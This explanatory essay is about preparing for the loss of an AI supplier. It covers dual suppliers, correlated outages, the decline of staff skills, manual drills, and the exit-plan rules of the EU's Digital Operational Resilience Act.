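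AI customers often get less notice than aid recipients. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for capacity elsewhere and offered its customers a discount on Google's Gemini. A hospital or bank can ask for a longer notice period in its contract, but a notice period won't help with an outage or a government ban.

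### What a second supplier protects

The simplest preparation is to have a second AI supplier. Suppose each of two systems is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, they will be down together for less than an hour a year.

In practice, the two systems may not fail independently. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, all had trouble on the same morning in June 2024. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, blocked access to both ChatGPT and Claude. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, the office will be without both for more than nine hours a year. An employer should check whether its suppliers use the same data centres and network companies. It should also run some real work through the second system every month, because instructions written for one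 model may not suit another.

A second supplier ensures that customers still get an answer, but it doesn't protect staff skills, because staff hand the same tasks to a different AI. Romania's needle exchanges likewise depended just as much on outside money after European grants replaced the Global Fund's. A second supplier may even speed up the loss of skill, since people work without AI for 88 hours a year with one supplier and may do so for less than one hour with two. Greater reliability also speeds up skill loss in the model of Singh and colleagues.

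Rehearsing a manual procedure does more to maintain skill. An insurer could switch off its AI for one morning every three months and have staff work from a short written guide, starting with urgent claims. The drill would show how many claims they can handle, how many mistakes they make, and whether they can reach the guide during an outage. It would mainly be a test, because four mornings a year are too few to keep most skills fresh. Staff who do badly would also need regular practice.

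Practice alone won't clear the backlog if the insurer has cut its claims team. The insurer could keep a list of former staff and trained colleagues in other departments, and pay them to join the drills.

### Exit plans under European law

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms in the European Union to prepare for losing a technology supplier. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must document and test an exit plan. The plan has to let the firm leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. The firm must identify alternatives and work out how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work back in-house. Its contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

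The law doesn't single out AI, but it covers an AI system that a bank buys to assess loans if lending counts as an important function. It requires much more than Romania or Serbia had when the Global Fund left. But a supplier that goes bankrupt or comes under a government ban may be unable to honour the transition period in its contract. Small firms may also have little power to negotiate with a large AI provider.

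The law also lets a bank plan to replace one AI supplier with another. A bank could therefore pass every test of its exit plan even if none of its employees could assess a loan without AI. For most loans this may not matter, because an applicant can wait a day or two for the second system. It matters more for work such as stopping a fraudulent payment, where an hour's delay can cost a customer their savings. For that work, the bank could state in its plan how many cases its staff can handle in an hour without AI and how accurate they must be. Supervisors who inspect the plan could then ask to see the results of the last drill.
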